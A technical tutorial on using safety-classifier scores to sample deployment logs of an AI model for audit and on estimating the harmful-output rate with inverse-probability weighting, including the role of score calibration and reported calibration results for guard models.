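# Calibrating safety-classifier scores before inverse-weighted estimation of harmful-output rates in deployment logs

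## The problem: a rare rate, a large log and few audits

The harmful-output rate of a deployed AI model is the share of its logged exchanges with users in which the model produced something harmful, such as help with a crime or abuse aimed at a person. Developers want this rate so they can compare releases and see whether a new safeguard worked. The log doesn't record which exchanges were harmful. Somebody has to read an exchange carefully to judge that, and a large service produces far more exchanges than people can read, so developers estimate the rate from a sample. Because harmful exchanges are rare, it helps to sample more heavily from those that an automatic classifier rates as suspicious. To correct for this uneven sampling, developers weight each sampled exchange by one divided by its probability of selection. The technique comes from survey statistics and is more than seventy years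 old. When developers apply it to safety logs, the classifier's scores look like probabilities. They need to know whether the scores really are probabilities, whether it matters, and how to correct them if it does.

### Why developers audit, and why a uniform sample finds so little

A *transcript* is one logged exchange between a user and the deployed model. Its *audit label* is the verdict, harmful or not, that a person or a stronger model reaches after careful review. The harmful-output rate is the share of all transcripts in the log that a correct audit would label harmful. Real audit labels contain mistakes, but the estimate is easier to follow if we first assume they are correct.

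User complaints are a poor substitute for audits. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Many harms there go unreported, some users do not report content they went looking for, and rare categories yield too few reports to track. The measured share correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because the user who asked for the harmful answer is often the only person who sees it.

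Careful labelling is slow and expensive. At Pinterest, relying on human review made studies slow and infrequent, until a language model using expert-reviewed prompts cut labelling time about fifteenfold and the cost more than tenfold. The company still labels only a daily sample, because people can view tens of millions of different items in a day.

The simplest sample is a uniform one, in which every transcript has the same chance of selection. It needs no classifier or weights, and the share of harmful transcripts in it is an unbiased estimate of the rate. But when harm is rare, almost every transcript in the sample is harmless. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used another OpenAI model to grade a large sample of ChatGPT traffic on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 replies, they counted 110.2 with disallowed sexual content,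 63.4 with harassment and 4.6 with extremist material. A random audit of a thousand of those replies would find no harassment about half the time and no extremist material about 95% of the time. Williams and colleagues graded some 700,000 conversations for that one model, but most audits are far smaller. Some harms are also far rarer, and the same paper points out that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a million.

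Rates this low still matter because the logs are so large. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude and estimated that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At the estimated rate, a service handling a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily.

The same problem arises in monitoring any system that rarely fails. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), a paper from Amazon, addresses how to estimate a deployed classifier's error rate with a fixed labeling budget. In one of its datasets, the classifier was wrong on 0.44% of 342,035 cases, so labeling a thousand cases chosen uniformly at random would yield about four or five errors.

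### What a classifier's score can and cannot tell

A safety classifier is a model that takes a transcript and returns a *score* between 0 and 1, which is higher for more suspicious transcripts. It takes little enough compute to run on the whole log. An artificial log with only two kinds of transcript shows how the scores are useful, and its numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

The log holds 1,000,000 transcripts. Group A contains 990,000, all with a score of 0.002, of which 495 (0.05%) are harmful. Group B contains the remaining 10,000, all with a score of 0.9, of which 3,000 (30%) are harmful. The true harmful-output rate is therefore 3,495 in 1,000,000, or 0.3495%. The developer knows the scores and group sizes, but not the harm rates.

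If the developer estimates the harmful-output rate by flagging every transcript with a score above 0.5, the flags cover group B, or 1.0% of the log. That is nearly three times the true rate, because 7,000 of the flags are false alarms, while the classifier misses only the 495 harmful transcripts in group A. Even a good classifier does not remove this problem when the harm is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the situation to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, suppose the test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Among a million people, it flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are not, so about one flag in a hundred is correct.

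Averaging the scores does no better. The mean score in the two-group log is 1.098%, more than three times the true rate. The average would be right if each score equalled the *harm probability*, the chance that a transcript with given features is harmful. Scores with this property are *calibrated*, so that among transcripts with a score of 0.2, one in five is harmful. The scores in this log are too high by a factor of three in one group, where a score of 0.9 goes with a harm probability of 0.3, and by a factor of four in the other, where a score of 0.002 goes with one of 0.0005. Such miscalibration is realistic, and Marsigli and Lopez de Haro assume that a deployed classifier's scores are "generally uncalibrated".

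The scores do rank the groups correctly, though. Group B is more dangerous by a factor of 600, and ranking it higher is enough to make the scores useful for deciding where to audit.

### Looking where the harm is, and what it does to the raw share

Suppose the developer audits each transcript independently, with a probability equal to 0.1 times its score. Statisticians call this *audit probability* the inclusion probability or, in other settings, the propensity score. It is 0.0002 for a transcript in group A and 0.09 for one in group B. On average, the developer audits 198 transcripts in A and 900 in B, or 1,098 in all, and chose the factor 0.1 to fit roughly that budget.

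Under the plan, about 270 of the 900 transcripts audited in group B are harmful, whereas a uniform sample of 1,098 transcripts would contain fewer than four harmful ones. The developer would have to audit about 77,000 uniformly sampled transcripts to find 270 harmful ones.

Flipping a separate biased coin for each transcript is called Poisson sampling. Its practical drawback is that the number of audits is random. One run may require 1,070 audits and the next 1,130, while the budget for reviewers stays the same. Skalnes and Oberst (2026) note this problem in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* and recommend a variant that fixes the number in advance. Independent coin flips are easier to reason about, and the formulas for the estimate are the same in both designs.

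Because of the tilt, the audited transcripts no longer resemble the log. About 270 of the 1,098 are harmful, a raw share of 24.6%, or seventy times the true rate. If the developer had audited only group B, the raw share would have been 30%. Both shares overstate how often the deployed model produces harmful output, because the developer picked transcripts that looked bad.

Real evaluations show similar and larger gaps. OpenAI keeps sets of "Challenging Prompts", taken from production traffic because earlier models misbehaved on them, and Williams and colleagues compared results on these sets with rates in ordinary traffic. For harassment, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21.0% of the challenging prompts, compared with 63.4 per 100,000 replies in production, so the selected set overstated the rate more than three-hundredfold. The ratio between the two rates varies by category, so no single divisor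 can correct the estimates. For sexual content, the overstatement was about sixtyfold. For non-violent wrongdoing, the challenging prompts produced no unsafe answers, while production had 11.4 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues also fitted a curve to earlier models to predict production rates from challenging-prompt rates, but it predicted only 0.7 per 100,000 for that category.

These prompts had no known probability of selection, so there is no principled way to estimate the rate in the log from them. In the two-group plan, by contrast, the developer set every audit probability and can look it up afterwards. For harms too rare to appear in a uniform sample, Williams and colleagues themselves suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and then correcting for the resulting bias.

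### Undoing the tilt

The correction weights each audited transcript by the number of logged transcripts it represents. If the developer audits one in 5,000 transcripts of a certain kind, each audited transcript represents 5,000. This *inverse weight* is one divided by the audit probability. In the example, it is 1/0.0002 = 5,000 for group A and 1/0.09, or about 11.1, for group B.

Some notation makes this exact. Number the transcripts from 1 to $N$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if transcript $i$ is harmful and 0 if it is not, let $\pi_i$ be its audit probability, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the developer audits it and 0 otherwise. The harmful-output rate is then the plain average $\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of it is

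$$\hat{\theta}_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The estimator sums the inverse weights of the audited transcripts that proved harmful and divides by the size of the log. Transcripts outside the audit have $a_i = 0$ and contribute nothing to the sum, so the formula needs labels only for the audited ones. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the estimator in 1952. The tutorial *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) gives it for population totals, with a proportion such as $\theta$ as a special case.

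The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the audits that the plan could have produced equals the true rate. Only $a_i$ is random here, and its average is the audit probability $\pi_i$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\theta}_{HT}\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i]\,y_i}{\pi_i}$$

$$= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_i\,y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i = \theta.$$

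The proof requires that the developer know each $\pi_i$ and that each $\pi_i$ be above zero. The developer must know $\pi_i$ because the value in the denominator has to cancel the probability used to select the transcript. If some $\pi_i$ are zero, the estimate can be biased. For example, a developer who audited only group B would get 0.30% on average even with correct weights, because the 495 harmful transcripts in group A could never enter the sum. The proof does not require the coin flips to be independent, so the formula also applies to designs with a fixed number of audits.

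The harm probability does not appear in the proof either. The risk score only sets priorities for review and never serves as a label, as Dobi and colleagues stress about their own system.

With the weights in place, the example works out as follows. The audit counts are averages over many runs of the plan.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
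| Score | 0.002 | 0.9 | |
| True harm rate | 0.05% | 30% | 0.3495% |
| Harmful transcripts | 495 | 3,000 | 3,495 |
| Audit probability | 0.0002 | 0.09 | |
| Audited transcripts | 198 | 900 | 1,098 |
| Audited and harmful | 0.099 | 270 | 270.099 |
| Inverse weight | 5,000 | 11.1 | |
| Weighted harmful count | 495 | 3,000 | 3,495 |

Dividing 3,495 by 1,000,000 recovers the rate of 0.3495%, even though the scores were wrong by factors of three and four. This is the average across audits, and estimates from single audits vary widely around it. The 0.099 in the table may be a sign of this.

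### Dividing by the weights instead of the log

A close relative of the formula replaces the size of the log with an estimate of it. An audited transcript stands for $1/\pi_i$ transcripts whether or not it is harmful, so the inverse weights of all audited transcripts should add up to roughly $N$. The Hájek estimator divides by that total:

$$\hat{\theta}_{H} = \frac{\sum_i a_i\,y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i a_i/\pi_i}.$$

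Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, trace it to a 1971 paper by Jaroslav Hájek and point out that it works even when $N$ is unknown. $N$ may be unknown if the developer wants the rate for part of the log, such as conversations about medicine, and learns only during the audit which transcripts belong to that part.

Estimating the log's size is useful even when the size is known, because an audit can by chance contain too many or too few transcripts with large weights. If an audit draws 190 transcripts from group A instead of 198, along with the usual 900 from B, the weights add up to 960,000, which is 4% less than the log's actual size. If every transcript in the log were harmful, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from this audit would be 96%, while the Hájek estimate would be the correct 100%.

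The tradeoff is that the Hájek estimator is biased, because its denominator is random too. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) gives an approximation for the bias under independent selection, which is inversely proportional to the expected number of audits. The direction of the bias depends on whether the heavily weighted items have higher or lower values than the rest. In the two-group log, the heavily weighted items are in group A, where harm is rare, so the estimate is biased slightly upward. The formula gives an average Hájek estimate of about 0.351%, compared with a true rate of 0.3495%.

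## Which probability belongs in the weight

The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators both divide by the audit probability, and neither contains the harm probability. The two probabilities are easy to confuse, because both attach to a single transcript, both usually rise with its score, and developers often compute the audit probability from the score. If $x_i$ stands for everything logged about transcript $i$, including its score, then the harm probability $h_i$ and the audit probability $\pi_i$ are

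$$h_i = P(y_i = 1 \mid x_i), \qquad \pi_i = P(a_i = 1 \mid x_i).$$

The weight must be based on the audit probability $\pi_i$, which depends on how the developer picks transcripts. A safety classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, so its score, accurate or not, is an estimate of the harm probability $h_i$, which depends on the deployed model and its users. In group B of the two-group log, $h_i$ is 0.3 and $\pi_i$ is 0.09. The developer could have raised $\pi_i$ to 0.5 without changing $h_i$.

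Research on medical treatments adds to the confusion because it weights patients by the inverse of the propensity score, the chance of receiving the treatment, and some papers advise calibrating that score. Gutman, Karavani and Shimoni (2022), in *Propensity score models are better when post-calibrated*, recalibrate it against a record of who received the treatment. Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, do the same. In a log audit, being audited corresponds to receiving the treatment, so the advice applies to a model that predicts which transcripts the developer audits. It does not apply to calibrating the safety classifier against harm labels.

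### A random draw with recorded probabilities

If a computer selected the transcripts at random and stored the probability it used for each, the analyst should use the stored probabilities. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) calls inverse weighting the standard correction when the selection probabilities are "known and logged", and *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) sets a similar condition. Neither mentions how well the score predicts harm.

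A bad score makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by making a risk score progressively worse at separating violating from harmless content, while keeping the labels fixed. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate throughout. The confidence interval widened by 27% under moderate degradation and by 63% under severe degradation, because the share of violating items in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. On a small breast-cancer dataset, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that choosing 50 items to label with a poorly aligned score gave a slightly less precise estimate than choosing them uniformly, though the difference was about the size of the simulation error.

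The stored number has to be the selection probability the sampler applied, which may differ from the number given to the sampler. Dobi and colleagues can draw a fixed number of items by giving each item a sampling weight $w$, based on its views and its score. For each item, the sampler draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, computes $-\log(U)/w$, and keeps the items with the smallest results. An item's selection probability is then approximately $1 - e^{-w\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the largest result kept. The team saves $\tau$ with every run because $w$ alone does not determine this probability.

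### Recalibrated scores in a draw that used raw ones

The most common mistake is to compute the weights from recalibrated scores after the audit sample has been drawn using the raw ones. In the two-group log, the analyst notices that the scores of 0.002 and 0.9 are far too high as estimates of harm, and correctly recalibrates them to 0.0005 and 0.3. The plan was to "audit with probability 0.1 times the score", so the analyst computes the weights from 0.1 times the recalibrated score, but the actual audit probabilities were 0.1 times the raw score.

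| | Group A | Group B | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited transcripts | 198 | 900 | 1,098 |
| Audited and harmful | 0.099 | 270 | 270.099 |
| Audit probability in the draw | 0.0002 | 0.09 | |
| Probability the analyst uses | 0.00005 | 0.03 | |
| Resulting weight | 20,000 | 33.3 | |
| Weighted harmful count | 1,980 | 9,000 | 10,980 |
| Sum of the weights | 3,960,000 | 30,000 | 3,990,000 |

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides 10,980 by the million transcripts in the log and gives 1.10%, about three times the true rate of 0.3495%. The Hájek estimator divides the same total by 3,990,000 and gives 0.275%, about a fifth too low. The Hájek error is harder to notice because the figure looks plausible.

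A small example from Deshpande and Kuleshov explains the first figure. If cases are selected with true probability $p$ but the analyst divides by $q$, their contribution is multiplied by $p/q$. That ratio is 4 in group A, where 495 harmful transcripts are counted as 1,980, and 3 in group B, where 3,000 are counted as 9,000.

The figure of 1.10% also equals the mean raw score, and this is no coincidence. Write $s_i$ for the raw score and $c$ for the factor 0.1. The draw audits transcript $i$ with probability $c s_i$, the transcript is harmful with probability $h_i$, and the analyst divides by $c h_i$. On average, the estimate is therefore

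$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c\,s_i\,h_i}{c\,h_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i.$$

The harm probabilities cancel, so the more accurate the recalibration, the closer the result is to the average of the uncalibrated scores, which the analyst could have computed without auditing anything.

If the analyst had used the raw scores in the weights without the factor 0.1, the Hájek estimator would have given 0.3495% on average, apart from its usual small bias, because a constant factor appears in both its numerator and its denominator and cancels. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate would have been too low by a factor of ten.

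Summing the weights catches the mistake, because they should add up to roughly the size of the log and, within any group, to roughly the size of that group. With the correct weights, the total for the two-group log typically varies by about 70,000 around one million, so a total of 3,990,000 cannot be chance. Rescaling the weights to add up to a million hides the discrepancy and leaves the analyst with the Hájek figure of 0.275%. The group totals still reveal the error, since the rescaled weights in group B add up to about 7,500 instead of 10,000.

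Recalibrated scores do belong in the weights if the developer used them to set the audit probabilities of a later draw.

A classifier update can cause the same error even if no one recalibrates the scores. Suppose the developer replaces the classifier after the draw, the new version scores the groups 0.0005 and 0.3, and a script rescores the whole log. An analyst who computes the weights from the score column gets 1.10% again. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes how this happens in systems that choose content for websites. These systems may store features as references to database entries that another process later updates, so the values available at analysis differ from those used in the decision. Editors may also override the system's choice. If the log then records only the editor's choice, the stored probability belongs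 to a different action. An audit has the same problem when a reviewer swaps a selected transcript for another.

Agarwal and colleagues address this by recording the probability at the moment of decision. They also store the model version and derive the random seed from each event's key, so that anyone can rerun the decision later. Dobi and colleagues store the sampled items with their weights every day. When they update the score model, they compare estimates based on the old and new versions. The two estimates should agree within sampling error, and in production the differences have been modest changes in interval width.

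### Transcripts with no chance of an audit

Many review systems do not sample transcripts at random. Staff read every transcript that scores above a threshold and none below it, so the audit probability is 1 above the threshold and 0 below. With a threshold of 0.5 in the two-group log, staff review only group B and miss the 14% of harmful transcripts in group A, so the estimated rate is again 0.30%.

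Recalibration cannot solve this problem. The audit included no transcripts from group A, so there is nothing for a weight to multiply. The analyst also cannot learn the harm probability in group A from the labels in group B, because those labels fix the recalibration curve only at a score of 0.9, and curves through that point can have very different values at 0.002. Without further assumptions, the audit shows only that the harmful-output rate lies between 0.30% and 99.3%. It does establish that the rate is 30% among transcripts scoring above 0.5, and the developer can publish that figure under that description.

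Wu, in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, calls this *deterministic undercoverage*: units with certain features can never enter the sample. Wu's example is an online survey in a population where 20% of people have neither internet access nor an email address. Weighting methods offer "no simple fix", because the sample represents a different population from the intended one. The problem is less serious when units are excluded at random. If a developer keeps a random tenth of its transcripts and draws the audit from those, every transcript still has a positive audit probability, equal to one tenth of its probability of being drawn if kept.

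When transcripts below a threshold go unreviewed, the remedy is to audit a random sample of them. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a Pinterest system that does this for low-quality content. A model scores the items that simpler filters could not settle. Items at or above a threshold go to human review by default, and the rest pass automatically, apart from a random audit sample. The system stores each label with its source, review or audit, and the audit probability. Weighting by the inverse of that probability, the team estimated that 13.18% of the low-quality items reaching the model passed automatically, which they could not have estimated from the reviewed items alone.

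In the two-group log, the staff could read all of group B and one in 1,000 transcripts from group A, which adds 990 audits. Group B transcripts then get a weight of 1 and group A transcripts a weight of 1,000, and the estimate averages 0.3495%, the correct rate. But those 990 transcripts include only half a harmful one on average, so the estimate from a single sample may be far from the correct rate.

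Deleted and opted-out transcripts also have an audit probability of zero, and are easier to overlook because they may be absent from the log. Suppose users remove 50,000 of a million transcripts before the draw, and the rate among the remaining 950,000 is 0.3495%. The rate among all million could then be anywhere from 0.33%, if every removed transcript was harmless, to 5.33%, if every one was harmful. Neither extreme is likely, but users may well be more inclined to delete sensitive conversations than other conversations, and we cannot tell from the log how much more.

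If $N$ still counts the removed transcripts, Horvitz–Thompson in effect treats all of them as harmless. Hájek does not use $N$, so it estimates the rate among the transcripts that remain. The analyst can make the two estimators comparable by counting only the remaining transcripts in $N$ and saying so.

If users delete transcripts after the draw but before review, the stored audit probabilities are too high, because a transcript had to be both selected and still available to be reviewed. If deletion is unrelated to harm among similar transcripts, the developer can correct this by multiplying the draw probability by the share of those transcripts that survived. Otherwise, selection depends on something the developer did not record, which is harder to correct.

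### Several routes into the audit

Transcripts often reach reviewers in more than one way. A developer may run a draw based on scores, add a uniform sample and also look at whatever users report. The weight then needs the probability that a transcript entered the audit by any route. If the routes select independently and route $r$ selects transcript $i$ with probability $\pi_i^{(r)}$, all of them miss it with a probability equal to the product of the separate chances of missing it. Hence

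$$\pi_i = 1 - \prod_r \left(1 - \pi_i^{(r)}\right).$$

Suppose the developer of the two-group log adds a uniform sample of one in 2,000 to the score-based draw. In group A, the combined probability of selection is $1 - 0.9998 \times 0.9995$, or about 0.0007, and the weight falls from 5,000 to about 1,429. In group B, it is $1 - 0.91 \times 0.9995$, or about 0.0905, and the weight barely changes. An analyst might instead keep the separate weights, which are 5,000 or 11.1 for transcripts from the score-based draw and 2,000 for those from the uniform sample. Adding the two weighted totals would then give 0.70% on average, because each sample represents the whole log and the sum counts it twice. Averaging the two separate estimates would be valid.

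The formula requires each audited transcript's selection probability under every route, including routes that did not select it. For a transcript from the uniform sample, the analyst still has to look up its score at the time of the draw to find its probability under the other route. *On combining independent probability samples* states this requirement for surveys and adds that the analyst may need identifiers to match units across samples. Without identifiers, the analyst could count a transcript twice if two routes selected it.

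If a flag always triggers a review, the probability of review by that route is 1, and so is the combined probability. A flagged transcript therefore has a weight of 1, even if it also appears in the uniform sample. Giving a flagged harmful transcript the uniform sample's weight of 2,000 would inflate the estimated number of harmful transcripts by 1,999.

Lohr (2021) lists the standard assumptions for surveys that sample from several overlapping lists. Together the lists must cover the population, the samples must be independent, and the researcher must know which lists each sampled unit belongs to. In one of Lohr's examples, a survey sampled families mainly by telephone, which was cheap but missed an estimated 20% of poor families. The survey added a sample by area and screened out every household with a telephone, so each family could be selected by only one route. A developer can do the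 same by excluding flagged transcripts from the uniform sample. The routes are then no longer independent, but the product formula is unnecessary because flagged transcripts have a weight of 1 and the others are weighted by the inverse of their probability in the uniform sample.

User reports are hard to use for inverse weighting because no one knows the probability that a user reports a given transcript. *Semiparametric Efficient Data Integration Using the Dual-Frame Sampling Framework* (2026) warns that when no one knows how units entered one of two samples, the problem resembles having data that are missing for reasons related to the missing values. User reports fit this description, since users often complain because the output was harmful. Even if users report one transcript in 10,000, it would be wrong to give each report a weight of 10,000.

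Analysts can often avoid this problem when estimating the harmful-output rate. If the log shows which transcripts users reported by a cutoff date, and staff audit all of them, those transcripts have an audit probability of 1. Staff then audit a random sample of the rest, drawn with recorded probabilities. The analyst does not need to know why users reported a transcript. This method fails when staff read only the reports that catch their attention.

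### Selection that nobody recorded

If staff chose the transcripts by hand, or the developer lost the record of how they were sampled, the audit probability has to be estimated by fitting a model that predicts from the logged features whether each transcript was audited ($a_i$). The model does not use harm labels.

Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, give the method for surveys of volunteers. They choose a formula $\pi(x_i,\beta)$ for the selection probability, such as a logistic regression, and find the parameters $\beta$ that maximize

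$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[a_i\log \pi(x_i,\beta) + (1-a_i)\log\big(1-\pi(x_i,\beta)\big)\Big].$$

The sum includes the people who did not take part, whose features survey researchers rarely know. A developer usually knows the features of every transcript because they are in the log. When group membership is the only feature, the fit reduces to counting. In group A, 198 of 990,000 transcripts gives a probability of 0.0002, and in group B, 900 of 10,000 gives 0.09.

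For a very large log, fitting the model to every transcript may be impractical. It is tempting to combine the audited transcripts with a random sample of the log and train a model to tell the two apart, but Chen and colleagues point out that this estimates the wrong probability and biases the result. With 1,098 audited transcripts and 1,098 others, the average predicted probability would be about one half, when the true average is about 0.0011. They keep the random sample but weight each of its members by the number of units it represents. The function to maximize becomes

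$$\ell^*(\beta) = \sum_{i \in \text{audit}} \log\frac{\pi(x_i,\beta)}{1-\pi(x_i,\beta)} + \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} d_i \log\big(1-\pi(x_i,\beta)\big),$$

where $d_i$ is 100 for every transcript if the sample is a random one in 100 of the log.

Assuming a constant audit probability is even worse. Prediction-powered inference combines a model's predictions with a small labelled sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the standard form of this method assumes a constant probability, and that its estimates may not converge to the true value if labelling depends on features. For the two-group log, a constant probability of 1,098 in a million would reproduce the raw share of 24.6%.

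A model can also predict selection too well. Gutman and colleagues warn that overfitting looks the same as some units having no chance of selection. If the features include a ticket number that exists only for reviewed transcripts, the model predicts a probability near 1 for every audited transcript and near 0 for the rest. The audited transcripts then all have weights of about 1, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 0.027%. The features should include only what was available when staff made their choice, and each prediction should come from a model that did not train on that transcript. The analyst can then recalibrate the predictions against the audit record.

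Even a well-fitted model relies on the assumption that, among transcripts with the same logged features, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to enter the audit. Suppose the staff skim group B before choosing, and audit 18% of its harmful transcripts but only 5.14% of its harmless ones. They still audit 900 in all, but 540 of these are harmful instead of 270. The model's estimated audit probability of 0.09 is perfectly calibrated, since 9% of group B entered the audit, and the group's weights add up to 10,000, as they should. But the group's weighted harmful count is 6,000, twice the true number, and the estimated rate for the log is 0.65%.

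How much this matters in practice is often unclear. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* examines surveys in seven African countries where some people did not take the test. Inverse weighting on observed characteristics changed the estimated prevalence only slightly in most countries. Models that allowed for unobserved reasons for not taking part gave higher estimates in several cases, though they need their own assumptions. A small change after weighting is therefore weak evidence that selection barely biased the estimate. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) calls estimating selection probabilities an open question for audits chosen opportunistically or by experts.

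Wu explains that the audited data alone cannot test the assumption, but they allow an indirect check. The analyst picks a variable that resembles harm and is known for every transcript, such as a second classifier's score. The analyst then fits two models that predict this variable from the logged features, one using only the audited transcripts and the other using the whole log. If the two models differ sharply, either the variable itself influenced selection and belongs among the features, or the assumption is doubtful.

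A small random audit with recorded probabilities is a more direct test. If the assumption holds, hand-picked and random transcripts with the same features should be harmful equally often. In the skimming example, about 30% of 200 random transcripts from group B would be harmful, against 60% of the hand-picked ones, and the difference would be obvious. In group A, 200 random transcripts would probably contain no harmful ones, whether or not the assumption held. So the test is weakest among low-scoring transcripts, where each audited one has the largest weight.

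## Testing whether an expressive model's score behaves like a probability

A developer who drew the audit at random and stored the audit probabilities can get an unbiased estimate even from badly calibrated scores. Calibration matters when an analyst treats a model's output as a probability, for example to predict how many harmful transcripts an audit will find or to estimate audit probabilities that nobody recorded. The model is often *expressive*, meaning flexible enough to fit very complicated patterns, such as boosted trees or a neural network. Its output lies between 0 and 1 but is not necessarily a probability.

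### How training pushes scores away from frequencies

Most classifiers learn by minimizing log-loss, which is $-\log s$ for a harmful example with score $s$ and $-\log(1-s)$ for a harmless one. Suppose a model cannot tell the transcripts in some group apart, so that they all get the same score $s$, and a share $h$ of them is harmful. The average loss on the group is

$$L(s) = -h\log s - (1-h)\log(1-s),$$

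which is lowest at $s = h$. Log-loss therefore favours calibrated scores. Gutman and colleagues give this as the reason why ordinary logistic regression usually comes out well calibrated, provided that its formula suits the data.

The argument fails when an expressive model can tell nearly all its training examples apart. Once every harmful training example scores above 0.5 and every harmless one below, more extreme scores lower the training loss. Doubling the log-odds, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.988 and 0.1 into 0.012. The model still makes mistakes on new transcripts, and long training moves those mistaken scores towards 0 or 1 as well. Scores that are too extreme are called *overconfident*.

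Developers often penalize large coefficients to prevent overfitting, but this can cause the opposite error. Gutman and colleagues point out that the penalized loss is no longer pure log-loss, so it has a different minimum. In the two-group log, a heavy penalty would pull both scores towards the overall rate of 0.35%. Group B would then score below its true harm rate of 30%, and group A would score above its true rate of 0.05%.

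### Training data with far more harm than the log

Harmful examples are scarce in ordinary traffic, so developers collect extra ones for training. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (*Safety Reconstructed*, 2026) trained a guard model, a classifier that screens prompts and responses, on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe. They converted its output into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

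Scores that are perfectly calibrated on such data are far too high on a deployment log. Let $t$ be the share of harm in the training data and $r$ the share in the log. By Bayes' rule, a transcript with score $s$ has a harm probability $h$ in the log given by

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{r/(1-r)}{t/(1-t)}.$$

With balanced training data, $t/(1-t)$ is 1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and a harmful-output rate of 0.3495% means odds of 0.0035 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.032 to 1, so the harm probability is about 3%. A transcript would need a score of 0.9965 to be as likely harmful as harmless.

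The effect on an average is just as large. A classifier that could distinguish only groups A and B, and was perfectly calibrated on balanced data, would score them 0.125 and 0.992. Its mean score over the log would be 13%, which is 38 times the true rate.

The formula assumes that harmful transcripts in the log resemble the harmful training examples, and likewise for harmless ones. This is rarely exactly true, because many training examples come from deliberate attacks. The formula also changes all the odds by the same factor, so if the odds are wrong by different factors, there must be another problem. In the two-group log, the actual scores of 0.002 and 0.9 imply odds that are too high by a factor of 4 in group A and 21 in group B, so a wrong base rate cannot fully explain the errors.

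### What studies of guard models found

Researchers in this area usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort a model's verdicts into bins by confidence, where a score of 0.02 counts as 98% confidence in "safe". For each bin, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin.

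Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine open guard models on twelve public datasets. They took each model's probabilities for its two verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescaled them to sum to one. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard on prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. Several models, including WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

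Calibration also depended on which model had written the responses. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on those from Zephyr. These figures are rough because the subsets held only 62 and 33 responses, but they suggest that the old calibration may not hold when a developer releases a new model.

A classifier's score for the same response can also change with the prompt, which directly affects the estimated harmful-output rate. When Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a blank, Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues found the same effect in a newer model, Qwen3Guard. Its probability of "unsafe" rose by 0.39 on average when they attached the same safe response to an unsafe prompt instead of a safe one. Such a model gives high "unsafe" scores to transcripts in which the deployed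 model properly refused a dangerous request.

Newer guard models are not clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues compared thirteen, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. One dataset, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

| Guard model | Average ECE, seven datasets | ECE on PHTest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 15.1% |
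| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 23.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 65.4% |

The order changes when all the texts are harmless, as nearly all are in a deployment log. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful texts than a log does. Even ToxicChat, the dataset with the smallest share of harmful texts in the study by Liu and colleagues, was 12.7% harmful, 36 times the rate in the two-group log.

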